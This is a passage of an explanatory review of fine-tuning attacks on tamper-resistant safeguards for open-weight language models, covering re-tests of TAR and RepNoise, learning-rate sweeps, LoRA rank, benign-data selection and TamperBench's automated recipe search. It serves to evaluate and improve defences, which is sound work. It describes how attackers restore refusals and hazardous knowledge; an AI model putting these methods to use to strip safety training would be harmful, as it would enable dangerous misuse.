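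The formula assumes that $p$ stays the same and that the runs are independent. Shuffling the data roughly satisfies these assumptions for a fixed recipe, but $p$ can be close to zero, for example if the learning rate is far too low, and then repeating the run achieves little. A sensible attacker would therefore change the settings as well as the seed. A defence with $p = 0.2$ makes the attacker run five attempts on average instead of one, which does add work, but not much when each attempt takes 1,000 steps.

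### A different trainer

Qi and colleagues then repeated the attacks with the standard trainer from Hugging Face, whose software is widely used for fine-tuning open models. The attacks were more consistent, and the RepNoise model became as harmful as the undefended one.

A fault in the original RepNoise code may partly explain this change. The software pads shorter answers in each batch with filler tokens so that all have the same length. The original code computed the loss on every token, including the prompt and the filler, so part of each update trained the model to predict filler. The standard trainer that replaced it computed the loss only on the answer. Other small differences between the two trainers may also have contributed. The standard trainer also generally made attacks on TAR more stable and more successful.

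Faults like this are easy to miss because a weak attack gives a defence's developers the result they hope for. Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of RepNoise's test items appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it. They repeated the experiment with three separate datasets and again found no significant difference between the defended and undefended models.

### Gentler first steps

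One of TAR's original test attacks raised the learning rate over 30 warm-up steps and then held it at 0.00002. In the re-tests, its results varied widely from seed to seed. Qi and colleagues lengthened the warm-up to 100 steps and then let the rate decay along a cosine curve. The data, optimiser, batch size, peak rate, number of steps and estimated compute ($8.8 \times 10^{17}$ operations) stayed the same. The modified attack consistently recovered most of the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio.

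Qi and colleagues chose this schedule after examining their less successful attacks. In those, the loss spiked in the first few steps, when the gradients were extremely large. They suspect that these gradients caused large, unintended changes to the weights and ruined the model's performance. With the longer warm-up, the spike mostly disappeared and the loss fell smoothly towards zero.

AdamW complicates this explanation a little. It rescales gradients, so each weight initially moves by roughly the current learning rate, however large its gradient is. A likelier problem is that the loss curves so sharply around TAR's weights that even a step of ordinary size overshoots. Over the first ten steps, a weight can move by about 0.0002 at a constant rate of 0.00002, compared with about 0.000037 with a 30-step warm-up and 0.000011 with a 100-step warm-up.

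The successful schedule's learning rate averaged about half its peak, so its 1,000 steps add up to about 500 steps at full rate, compared with about 985 for the original schedule. The attack therefore succeeded even though it moved the weights less far from their released values. Qi and colleagues changed the warm-up and the decay together, so their comparison can't separate the two effects, but the loss curves suggest that the early steps mattered most.

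TAR's simulated attacks could include this schedule, but they would have to be much longer to cover the same distance as before. Each simulated attack lasts 64 steps, so it would end before the 100-step warm-up did. Those 64 steps would be equivalent to only about 21 steps at the full learning rate.

Researchers have seen this pattern with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier. Qi and colleagues note that, after a decade of research, small changes in the attack still regularly break published defences. Some of those defences worked by making the gradients hard for an attacker to use. TAR seems to do something similar by disrupting the optimiser at the start of training, but once past that stage, an attacker can still easily restore the hazardous knowledge.

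### LoRA and the average over 28 attacks

Two of TAR's original test attacks had the same hyper-parameters, except that one trained all the weights and the other used LoRA. The TAR paper reported that the LoRA version largely broke the safeguard, and Qi and colleagues reproduced this result. But the main table in the TAR paper averaged the results of all 28 attacks, of which only two used LoRA. Twenty of the 28 were variations of one attack on one dataset.

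Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and two raise it to 65%. The average is 27.9%, close to guessing, but an attacker who reads the individual results will use one of the two that work. For the worst case $D$, the relevant figure is 65%, and adding more failed attacks to the table does not lower it.

### Recovery from harmless data

RepNoise and TAR are both supposed to remove harmful information from the model. Qi and colleagues argue that if the information is gone, training on data that doesn't contain it shouldn't bring it back. Fine-tuning a RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples was enough to restore much of its willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. Qi and colleagues tried two such sets of examples, one that taught the model an obedient persona and one taken from the ordinary instructions in Alpaca.

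Training TAR on biology text from the retain set, the text whose content TAR is supposed to preserve, also recovered much of the accuracy on WMDP-Bio when the learning rate had the longer warm-up and cosine decay. The test asks about expert-level biology, so the model may have learned some of the answers from this text. But some runs on biology text also restored accuracy on the chemistry and cybersecurity questions. Biology text can't have taught the model much about cybersecurity, so that knowledge was very probably still in the weights.

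Tamirisa and colleagues report a seemingly contrary result, but they used a learning rate of 0.000002, a tenth of the peak rate in the re-tests. Fine-tuning a TAR model on economics text raised its economics score by 5 points, while its accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The safeguard may have survived because the data was about economics or because the low learning rate barely changed the weights, and the experiment doesn't show which.

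The early TAR model's much higher score in the chat format, mentioned earlier, is further evidence that the knowledge remained. Adding just the special marker that normally opens a text raised the same model's accuracy from 24.0% to 39.8%. Tamirisa and colleagues traced the weakness to their retain data, which contained a lot of the material they wanted the model to forget. After they cleaned the data and retrained the model, it scored between 24% and 28% in all four formats that Qi and colleagues tried.

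### The loss of general ability

The cleaned-up model was worse at harmless biology. Qi and colleagues asked it 100 basic questions, such as what microbiology is, and it often produced gibberish. They measured this with perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. Using the small model GPT-2, they found a perplexity of 3.8 for the undefended model's answers, 5.0 for the early TAR model's and 16.4 for the cleaned-up model's.

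The damage extended well beyond biology:

| Test | Undefended model | Cleaned-up TAR model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 21.1% |

Tamirisa and colleagues measured this version of TAR's general ability with MMLU, where a model only has to favour one of four letters. The losses were much larger on tests that require it to write out an answer, and it lost most of its ability in school mathematics. TAR also weakened the model's existing refusals. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, the share of fully harmful answers rose from 4.3% to 18.8%. Despite these losses, a longer warm-up can defeat the safeguard.

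### From thousands of steps to hundreds

Tamirisa and colleagues corrected the seeds. In the current version of their paper, from February 2025, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps instead of thousands and average each result over three seeds.

This narrower claim is compatible with the re-tests, because Qi and colleagues ran all their attacks on TAR for 1,000 steps, and TAR became less reliable after about 500. But a limit stated in steps means little without a learning rate, since 500 steps at one rate can move the weights ten times as far as the same number at another.

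### Sweeping the learning rate

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked nine defended models, and one model whose developers had filtered its pretraining data, at up to five learning rates with three seeds each. Most of the nine defences are unlearning methods that were not designed to resist fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues were comparing them with their own new defence, which slows training by making the loss curve more sharply, so they had some reason to want the older methods to look weak. However, Domenic Rosati had also led the work on one of those older methods, RepNoise.

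| Defence | Score before attack | 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.000008 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.48 | 93 (0.61) | 30 (0.65) | 20 (0.62) | 20 (0.63) | 10 (0.61) |
| ELM | 0.20 | 120 (0.61) | 33 (0.64) | 30 (0.63) | 23 (0.62) | 20 (0.67) |
| RepNoise | 0.33 | 510 (0.47) | 40 (0.63) | 30 (0.62) | 30 (0.63) | 33 (0.65) |
| RMU | 0.26 | 510 (0.56) | 40 (0.63) | 33 (0.63) | 30 (0.63) | 23 (0.65) |
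| RR | 0.25 | 300 (0.60) | 33 (0.61) | 30 (0.64) | 23 (0.61) | 23 (0.64) |
| TAR | 0.29 | 510 (0.31) | 126 (0.61) | 76 (0.62) | 66 (0.64) | 66 (0.62) |
| GradDiff | 0.23 | 510 (0.44) | 223 (0.57) | 90 (0.62) | 70 (0.62) | 50 (0.62) |
| NPO-SAM | 0.28 | 510 (0.46) | 73 (0.61) | 46 (0.62) | 43 (0.63) | 63 (0.65) |
| NPO | 0.28 | 510 (0.51) | 66 (0.61) | 46 (0.61) | 40 (0.62) | 46 (0.63) |
| SimNPO | 0.34 | 510 (0.50) | 63 (0.61) | 43 (0.63) | 40 (0.63) | 30 (0.62) |

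The columns are learning rates. The first number in each cell is the average number of steps before the model passed 60% on WMDP-Bio or diverged. Rosati and colleagues define divergence as a doubling of the model's perplexity, and they marked none in these rows. The number in brackets is the average score at the last step, on a scale from 0 to 1. The runs appear to have stopped at 510 steps, so "510 (0.31)" means TAR never reached 60% and finished at 31%.

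At the lowest learning rate, seven of the nine defences lasted the full 510 steps. At 0.000005, TAR passed 60% after about 126 steps, and almost all the others did so in fewer than 80. At 0.000008 and above, no defence lasted longer than 90 steps on average. Rosati and colleagues conclude that every earlier method fails when the learning rate varies.

The undefended model started at 48% and needed 93 steps to pass 60% at the lowest learning rate, so some of the training must have improved its test performance in ways unrelated to undoing a defence. At 0.000005 it took 30 steps, so ELM, at 33 steps, hardly delayed the attack, while TAR slowed it by a factor of about four. At 0.00001, TAR slowed it by a factor of a little over three. These delays are real, but they amount to tens of steps.

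An average can hide a weak defence, as it does for GradDiff. At a learning rate of 0.000005, GradDiff averaged 223 steps with a standard deviation of 248. Three runs would give those figures if two passed 60% after about 80 steps and the third lasted all 510. An attacker who tried a few seeds would therefore probably have needed only about 80 steps, even though GradDiff's average is higher than TAR's at that rate.

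The sweep by Rosati and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the revised TAR paper. Tamirisa and colleagues found a plateau lasting 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002, whereas the sweep broke TAR in about 66 steps at both 0.00001 and 0.00003. Learning rate alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Rosati and colleagues list Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the model for all the defences, while Tamirisa and colleagues defended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The training data or other settings may also have differed.

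An attacker needs very little compute to try several learning rates. One run of average length in each of TAR's five columns takes 844 steps in total, fewer than a single 1,000-step attack. An evaluator needs just as little, so there is no good reason to publish a defence after testing it at only one or two rates.

TAR may also have stayed below 60% at the lowest rate because the run was short, rather than because the defence worked. With AdamW, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps gives a rough limit on how far each weight can move. If the rates were constant, TAR passed 60% after a distance of 0.00063 at a rate of 0.000005, 0.00061 at 0.000008 and 0.00066 at 0.00001. The 510 steps at 0.000001 cover only 0.00051. On this estimate, another 100 to 150 steps might have been enough. The estimate could easily be too low, because RMU passed 60% after a distance of 0.0002 at 0.000005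 but still hadn't done so after 0.00051 at the lowest rate, so a longer run would be needed to settle the question.

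## Training for longer

The number of steps is the easiest setting for an attacker to change, because the attacker only has to leave the run going. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) points out that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run a few thousand more at very little extra cost. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) estimates that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

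They also find that defenders claim more resistance than other researchers can confirm. Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the most that has held up in an outside test is several hundred steps. Some of this gap may come from counting examples in one case and steps in the other. Ten thousand examples make 1,250 steps in batches of eight, but only about 156 in batches of 64.

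### Doubling the attack

Researchers who study adversarial examples ran into the same problem earlier. An attack on an image classifier makes many small changes to the image, one per iteration, and a defence can look strong because the tester stopped too soon. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore advises testers to plot the attack's success against the number of iterations and to check that doubling the number doesn't increase success. It adds that few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

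*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-evaluates a defence whose developers had reported 48.4% accuracy under attack. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 iterations and to 10% with 250. Further iterations made no difference, so the attack had passed the doubling test. But repeating it three times on each image lowered accuracy to 7%, and a different attack algorithm lowered it to zero. The doubling test can show that more iterations won't improve an attack, but another attack may still do better.

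The advice needs some adjustment for fine-tuning. Attacks on images usually stay within a fixed distance of the original image, so extra iterations search the same region more thoroughly. Extra fine-tuning steps, however, can move the weights farther from their starting values and may damage the model's general ability. Because the last checkpoint may be worse than an earlier one, a tester should compare the best checkpoints of the longer and shorter runs.

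A cosine schedule brings the learning rate close to zero at the end of every run, so the curve flattens even if the attack could have gone further. To apply the doubling test properly, the tester has to start a new run with a schedule twice as long.

### Six defences and 72 runs

Zloczower and colleagues tested how well six defences hold up as training continues. The defences were Vaccine, VAA, Booster, the self-destruction defences CTRAP and SDD, and SAM-unlearning, which trains a model so that small changes to its weights don't undo the unlearning. They applied each defence to Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. They then attacked each of the 24 defended models at peak learning rates of 0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.0001, for a total of 72 runs, and attacked the four undefended models in the same way.

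Everything else stayed fixed, including the 9,000 harmful BeaverTails examples and the 3,375 steps. Each run produced 21 checkpoints, spaced closely at the start and further apart later. At every checkpoint, Zloczower and colleagues used a StrongREJECT judge to score the model's answers to 1,000 new harmful prompts. They measured capability by average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests, with 600 questions in total. They call the plots of harmfulness and capability "cost curves".

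In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average rise was 0.372 and the largest was 0.520. These increases are large, since even the undefended Llama-3.1 model reached only 0.528 at the highest learning rate. At that rate, the six defended Llama-3.1 models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, so the defences made almost no difference after three passes through the data.

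Other runs at the highest learning rate ended quite differently:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability at release | Capability at the end | Relative change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 | +19% |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 | −13% |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 | −44% |
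| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 | −11% |

The attacker clearly succeeded in the Vaccine run, ending up with a model both more harmful and more capable than the released one. CTRAP is designed to make harmful training damage the model, but here the damage was small. The 13% loss is slightly over the 10% limit that Hossain and colleagues use with a different test, and an attacker might well accept it.

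VAA on Qwen3 did better. By the end of the run, the model's capability was close to 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions, so it would have been of little use. But its harmfulness had peaked earlier, and an attacker would look for a checkpoint where the model was already harmful and still capable.

VAA on Zephyr gave the best result of any defence, and the result held at all three learning rates. However, the released model's capability was 36% below that of the undefended Zephyr model (0.425 against 0.664), so its low harmfulness could come from incoherent answers rather than refusals. Fine-tuning the same model on a harmless task would help distinguish these explanations. If it couldn't learn that task either, its low harmfulness would probably be due more to damage than to durable refusals.

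### How much longer the training really was

The 72 runs don't completely separate the effect of training for longer from the effect of seeing more distinct data. Every step of the first pass, which ends at step 1,125, uses new examples. After that the examples repeat in the same order. Only three of the 21 checkpoints, at steps 1,557, 2,292 and 3,375, come after the first pass.

More data could help the attacker even without more steps. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* reports that PATCHER protected best against small attack datasets and gradually weakened as the datasets grew. The paper suggests that larger datasets make the gradients noisier, so the attack can move the model in directions the defender never simulated.

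The learning-rate schedule distorts both ends of the curves. Fifteen of the checkpoints fall within the warm-up. If the learning rate rises linearly, the first 104 steps are equivalent to only about 16 at the peak rate. Someone planning a 100-step attack would use a much shorter warm-up, so the early checkpoints probably make the defences look longer-lasting than they are. Because the learning rate later decays, the third pass contributes only about 7% of the run's summed learning rate, compared with about 54% for the first and 39% for the second. Going from one pass to three less than doubles the distance the weights could move.

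The extra passes often weren't needed. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass, over the same range of training as in the undefended model. This suggests that many of the defences would have failed against a single pass of the same data.

The defences' published results came from much milder tests. *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (2025), which introduced VAA, normally used 1,000 fine-tuning examples, 10% of them harmful. Five passes through that data in batches of eight take 625 steps, during which the model trains on a harmful example 500 times. In each of the newer attack's 72 runs, the model trained on a harmful example 27,000 times. That is 54 times as many, in 5.4 times as many steps, so length is only part of the difference.

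### Reducing a curve to one number

Measuring harmfulness only once can mislead. If the tester stops early, a defence that would have collapsed a few hundred steps later looks successful. If the tester measures only at the end, VAA on Qwen3 appears less harmful than it was at its peak, and a defence that lasted for most of the run looks no better than one that failed immediately. Measuring capability alongside harmfulness at each checkpoint also shows whether the attacker ever had a model that was both harmful and useful.

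Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, summarise the whole curve with what they call the tamper resistance integral:

$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt$$

Here $S(t)$ is the share of WMDP-Bio questions that the model gets wrong after $t$ steps, and $C(t)$ is its average accuracy on three general tests. The attacks on each model use four datasets and run for 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002, with both quantities measured every 100 steps. The published scores all lie between 0 and 1, so in practice the integral is an average over the run.

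Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two models keep a capability of 0.6 throughout. In both, $S$ starts at 0.75 and drops to 0.35 when the safeguard fails, at step 400 in the first model and step 50 in the second. The product of capability and $S$ ends at 0.21 in both, but its average over the run is 0.40 for the first model and 0.23 for the second.

Multiplying safety by capability at each step also prevents a misleading result. Suppose a model is perfectly safe but useless for the first half of an attack, then fully capable but dangerous for the second half. Its average safety and average capability are both 0.5, and the product of those averages is 0.25. The integral is zero because the model was never safe and capable at once.

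TAR came last of the eleven models that Dahlgren and Muhamed tested, with 0.145 in their table (0.161 in their text). Its high average safety score, 0.917, means that it answered only about 8% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. Guessing would get 25%, so the model presumably often failed to give a valid answer. Its average capability was 0.144.

Small differences in the score mean very little. A Llama-3 model defended with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activations during training, scored 0.321, while an undefended Llama-3.1 model scored 0.316. Changing the batch size from eight to four moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than four times that gap. Each benchmark used only 100 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points.

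A more basic problem is that a safeguard can improve its integral by delaying harm, whereas an attacker needs only one good checkpoint. In the made-up example, both attackers end up with equally dangerous models. The integral also stops at 500 steps, so it can't distinguish a safeguard that fails at step 600 from one that never fails. For the worst case $D$, the relevant figure is the highest harmfulness at any checkpoint that meets the capability condition. The full curves include this figure, at least for the recipe tested, but it can't be recovered from the integral.

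Delay is still worth measuring. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) counts an image classifier that withstands 100 iterations of an attack before breaking as more resistant than one that withstands 10, even though both end at zero accuracy. The practical value of a delay depends on the price of the extra steps. If several thousand steps cost tens of dollars, making the attack ten times longer would deter only a casual attacker.

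### When a rise counts as a failure

Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs, but that doesn't prove that every defence failed. Some of the released models scored close to zero, so their scores had almost no room to fall. The smallest rise was 0.022, equivalent to 44 of the 1,000 answers going from 0 to 0.5 while the rest stayed the same. A small rise may mean that the safeguard held or that there was little safety to remove. The second explanation is a real possibility for SAM-unlearning on Zephyr, which was already more harmful at release than the other defended Zephyr models.

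Whether a defence counts as having failed depends on the threshold $\phi$. If $\phi$ were each defended model's own harmfulness at release, all 72 runs would count as failures, including the one in which harmfulness rose by 0.022. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* suggests using the harmfulness of the original model, before anyone defended or attacked it. This allows a small rise if the defence made the model safer before the attack, as it did for five of the six defended Zephyr models. The same paper describes a weaker option, in which the attacked model only has to be less harmful than an undefended model after a successful attack, but offers it only as an early research goal and doesn't consider it a real defence. By that standard, all six defences on Llama-3.1 succeeded at the highest learning rate, because their harmfulness was at most 0.527, compared with 0.528 for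 the undefended model. A fixed threshold such as 0.1 gives more sensible results, since VAA on Zephyr stays below it and Vaccine on Llama-2 goes far above it.

Harmfulness can also rise without the defence losing its advantage over ordinary safety training. In the original tests of VAA on Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmful answers rose from 17.7% after one pass to 22.1% after five. With ordinary safety training it rose from 26.9% to 33.1%, so VAA's lead grew slightly, from 9 points to 11, at least within 625 steps. Booster's lead shrank from 7 points to less than 3 over the same period.

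Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack outside a defence's stated limits is useful research but doesn't break the defence. VAA was tested on data that was at most 20% harmful, and the paper on it says that the method doesn't prevent safety breakdowns entirely. A run on purely harmful data doesn't contradict the paper, but it does show that the original results are a poor guide to what happens after an open-weight release, where nobody can limit the attacker to 20% harmful data.

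Zloczower and colleagues used one random seed, one attack dataset and one finite training length. These limits hardly weaken the evidence from the successful attacks, since more seeds or datasets could only give the attacker more options. The quality of the defences is a more serious concern for that evidence, because Zloczower and colleagues trained the defended models themselves and adapted SAM-unlearning from removing biological knowledge to refusing harmful requests. A better-tuned version might have lasted longer.

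The same limits matter a great deal for VAA on Zephyr. After one failed run, the recipe's chance of success could still be as high as 95% at the usual confidence level. The defence and the attack also both used BeaverTails data, which should have made the defender's job easier, and PATCHER lost most of its advantage when the attack data came from Toxic-DPO. Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether VAA on Zephyr would survive a longer attack. They argue that enough training will move any of these models beyond the region its defence protects, but 3,375 steps were too few to test this for VAA on Zephyr.

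## Adapter rank, data mix and automated search over recipes

The learning rate and the number of steps limit how far training can move the weights, while the adapter rank and the training data affect the direction in which they move. An attacker sets all four, and the best choice for one often depends on the others.

### What a low-rank update can change

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving a weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and training two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to it:

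$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If the layer takes in $n_{\text{in}}$ numbers and produces $n_{\text{out}}$, then $A$ has $r$ rows and $n_{\text{in}}$ columns, and $B$ has $n_{\text{out}}$ rows and $r$ columns. The constant $\alpha$ scales the update. At rank 1, $A$ is a single row and $B$ is a single column. The layer computes how strongly its input matches $A$ and adds $B$, scaled by that match, to its output, so the adapter can pick out one pattern and push the output in one direction. A rank-$r$ adapter has $r$ such pairs of a row and a column.

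The adapter has $r(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$ trainable numbers, compared with $n_{\text{in}} \times n_{\text{out}}$ in the full matrix. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in the earlier example, each unit of rank adds 8,192 numbers, so even rank 64 gives only 524,288, 3.1% of the full matrix's total. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the memory savings are a large part of LoRA's appeal, because optimisers like AdamW also store two running averages for every weight they train. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. An attacker with a fixed budget can therefore attack larger models or run more attempts.

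Hu and colleagues suspected that adapting a model to a new task needs only a low-rank change, and found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3, where the full rank is 12,288. Whether to refuse is a fairly simple choice, so a low-rank adapter can plausibly reverse a model's refusals. Teaching a model many separate facts might take a higher rank, but if unlearning has only suppressed facts the model had already learned, a low-rank change could bring them back.

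Evidence on rank is thin and mostly comes from related problems. *SPQR* (2025) fine-tuned image-generating models on harmless data with adapters of rank 4, 8 and 16, and found that higher ranks weakened safety more. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) varied the rank from 4 to 512 and found that the effect depended on the attack. Low ranks made models more vulnerable to poisoned data meant to degrade their overall performance, while high ranks made them more vulnerable to backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour. The attacker doesn't choose the rank in either paper. An attacker who does can try several, so a defence that works at only some ranks offers little protection.

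### Why LoRA and full fine-tuning can give different results

Full fine-tuning could in principle reach any model that LoRA produces, because the attacker can add $BA$ to $W_0$ and discard the adapter. A safeguard that survived every possible change to the full weights would therefore survive LoRA. But a test of full fine-tuning covers only a few of those changes, and LoRA produces different ones.

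The difference starts with the first update. LoRA begins with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so that the adapter initially does nothing. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix. One step of plain gradient descent changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W_{\text{full}} = -\eta\, G, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{LoRA}} = -\eta \left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^{2} G A^{\top}\! A$$

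The factor $A^{\top}\! A$ keeps only the part of the gradient that acts on $r$ randomly chosen input directions. With rank 16 and a width of 4,096, that is 0.4% of the directions. If a defence works by creating extreme gradients around the released weights, LoRA may avoid most of the disruption. This could be one reason TAR, which was trained only against full fine-tuning, did worse against LoRA. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

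The same learning rate also changes the weights by different amounts in LoRA and full fine-tuning. On its first step, AdamW moves each entry of $B$ by about $\eta$. With rank 16, $\alpha = 32$ and entries of $A$ around 0.01, a typical weight in the full matrix then changes by about $2 \times \sqrt{16} \times 0.01\,\eta = 0.08\,\eta$, compared with $\eta$ in full fine-tuning. The gap changes as training continues, and a small but coordinated change can have a large effect on the output. Even so, a defence that resists full fine-tuning up to some learning rate may not resist LoRA up to the same rate. Changing $\alpha$ has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate, as Hu and colleagues point out, so the two can't be judged separately.

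The random starting values of $A$ give the attacker another source of variation. In the MIT master's thesis *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) attacked TAR with full and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Models protected by TAR resisted tampering better than models without safeguards, but the same attack succeeded from some initialisations and failed from others. Zhang treats this as a critical security risk, since one successful run is enough. Qi and colleagues had also found that results varied between seeds.

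*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* argues that most earlier defences of this kind were designed for LoRA and similar methods, which constrain the update, and that they fall short when the attacker trains all the weights. TAR has the opposite weakness, to parameter-efficient methods. Tamirisa and colleagues expected that future work could easily patch it, as they had done with another attack. They may be right about any one method, but a defender would need to cover both full fine-tuning and LoRA, including LoRA at several ranks and scales.

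### What the data adds to the gradient

Suppose a share $p$ of the training examples is harmful and the rest is benign. If $g_h$ and $g_b$ are the average gradients on the two kinds of data, the expected gradient for a batch is

$$g = p\,g_h + (1-p)\,g_b$$

To see what this does to the model, take an approximation that Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, use to measure how one training example affects another. A small step on one example lowers the loss on a second by about $\eta$ times the inner product of their gradients. Applied to the mixture, this gives

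$$\text{fall in harmful loss} \approx \eta\left[p\lVert g_h\rVert^2 + (1-p)\langle g_h, g_b\rangle\right]$$

$$\text{fall in benign loss} \approx \eta\left[p\langle g_h, g_b\rangle + (1-p)\lVert g_b\rVert^2\right]$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the harmful and benign gradients each have length 1 and their inner product is −0.2. Training only on harmful data lowers the harmful loss by $\eta$ per step but raises the benign loss by $0.2\eta$, so the model gradually gets worse at ordinary work. If a fifth of the data is benign, the harmful loss still falls by $0.76\eta$ per step, and the benign loss now falls by $0.04\eta$. Benign data can therefore help an attacker meet the capability condition, though it slows the harmful training. This is a particular problem for defences that rely on harmful training damaging the model.

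If the inner product is positive instead, training on benign data alone lowers the harmful loss. The sign depends on the examples, and Guan and colleagues looked for the benign ones that weaken refusals most. They chose 100 from an ordinary instruction dataset, favouring those with unusually large gradients, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on them. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the model's answers from 1 to 5, and MT-Bench, a conversation test, measured general ability.

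| Training data | Harmfulness | MT-Bench score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.18 | 5.40 |
| 100 random examples from Dolly | 1.21 | 2.91 |
| All of Dolly | 1.61 | 3.36 |
| 100 selected examples from Dolly | 3.71 | 3.48 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.55 | 3.62 |

The selected examples weakened refusals about as much as openly harmful ones did. Many of the examples that Guan and colleagues first selected had very short answers. The researchers suggest that short answers are effective because safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, and fine-tuning on short answers retrains those words. Models trained on these examples gave harmful but very brief replies, so they adjusted the selection to favour longer answers.

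MT-Bench scores also drop sharply in every row after the first, including by 46% after training on random benign examples. Those 100 assorted instructions evidently didn't exercise the model's general ability, which benign data must do to preserve it.

Hiding harmful data behind benign examples mainly matters for fine-tuning services, which can screen what customers upload. But these results also matter for open-weight defences, because a defence trained to resist gradients from harmful text may not resist gradients from other text. TAR, for example, is vulnerable to fine-tuning on its own retain data.

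Many published tests fix $p$ at 10% or 20%. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, for instance, normally mixes 200 harmful examples with 800 mathematics problems. This reasonably models contaminated data, but an attacker can choose any share of harmful examples. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) attacks six models with rank-16 adapters and 5 to 100 purely harmful examples, using three seeds for each combination. It is careful to present its results on mixed data as evidence about accidental contamination only.

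### TamperBench searches the settings together

*TamperBench* (KDD 2026) uses Optuna, a program that picks each new recipe based on the results of earlier ones, to vary the settings jointly. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Sixteen were ordinary Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and the other five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the developers of TAR, CRL, ReFAT, RR and LAT had defended and released.

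They used nine attacks:

- Two trained on openly harmful examples, one with full fine-tuning and one with LoRA.
- One trained on harmful examples translated into French.
- Three used jailbreak-tuning, which attaches a jailbreak prompt to each harmful training example so that the model learns to give in to it.
- Two trained on harmless text, again with full fine-tuning and with LoRA.
- One left the weights alone and optimised artificial inputs to the model.

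Each of the eight fine-tuning attacks got 40 trials per model, which comes to 6,720 training runs. (The attack on inputs used a single fixed configuration, because one run cost seven to eight times as much as a fine-tuning run.) The search covered these settings:

| Setting | Values |
| --- | --- |
| Learning rate | Anywhere from 0.000001 to 0.001, sampled on a logarithmic scale |
| Maximum steps | 16, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 |
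| Schedule | Constant or cosine |
| Prompt format | Three options |
| LoRA rank | 8, 16, 32 or 64 |
| LoRA scaling | Fixed at $\alpha = 2r$ |
| Batch size | Fixed at 16 |
| Optimiser | Fixed as AdamW |
| Training examples | Fixed at 1,350 |

The highest learning rate is 1,000 times the lowest, whereas in TAR's original biology tests it was 20 times the lowest. After the 40 trials, Hossain and colleagues discarded the runs in which MMLU-Pro fell by more than 10% and kept the most harmful of the rest.

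Every model's worst-case score exceeded 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90, and CRL scored 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended Llama model it was built from. Only TAR scored clearly lower, by 0.12. This is partly because it still refused an average of 38% of harmful requests after the malicious attacks, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But TAR had already damaged the model so much that it scored close to chance on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, before any attack.

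Averaged over the models, full fine-tuning scored 0.82 and LoRA 0.81, so a tuned LoRA attack is almost as effective even though it trains far fewer parameters. The strongest attack, one of the jailbreak-tuning methods, averaged 0.84 and scored highest on 14 of the 21 models.

Small models looked safer mostly because they were less capable. Under malicious attacks, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 0.84. The smaller model refused only slightly more often (12% versus 10%), but its answers were vaguer and less convincing.

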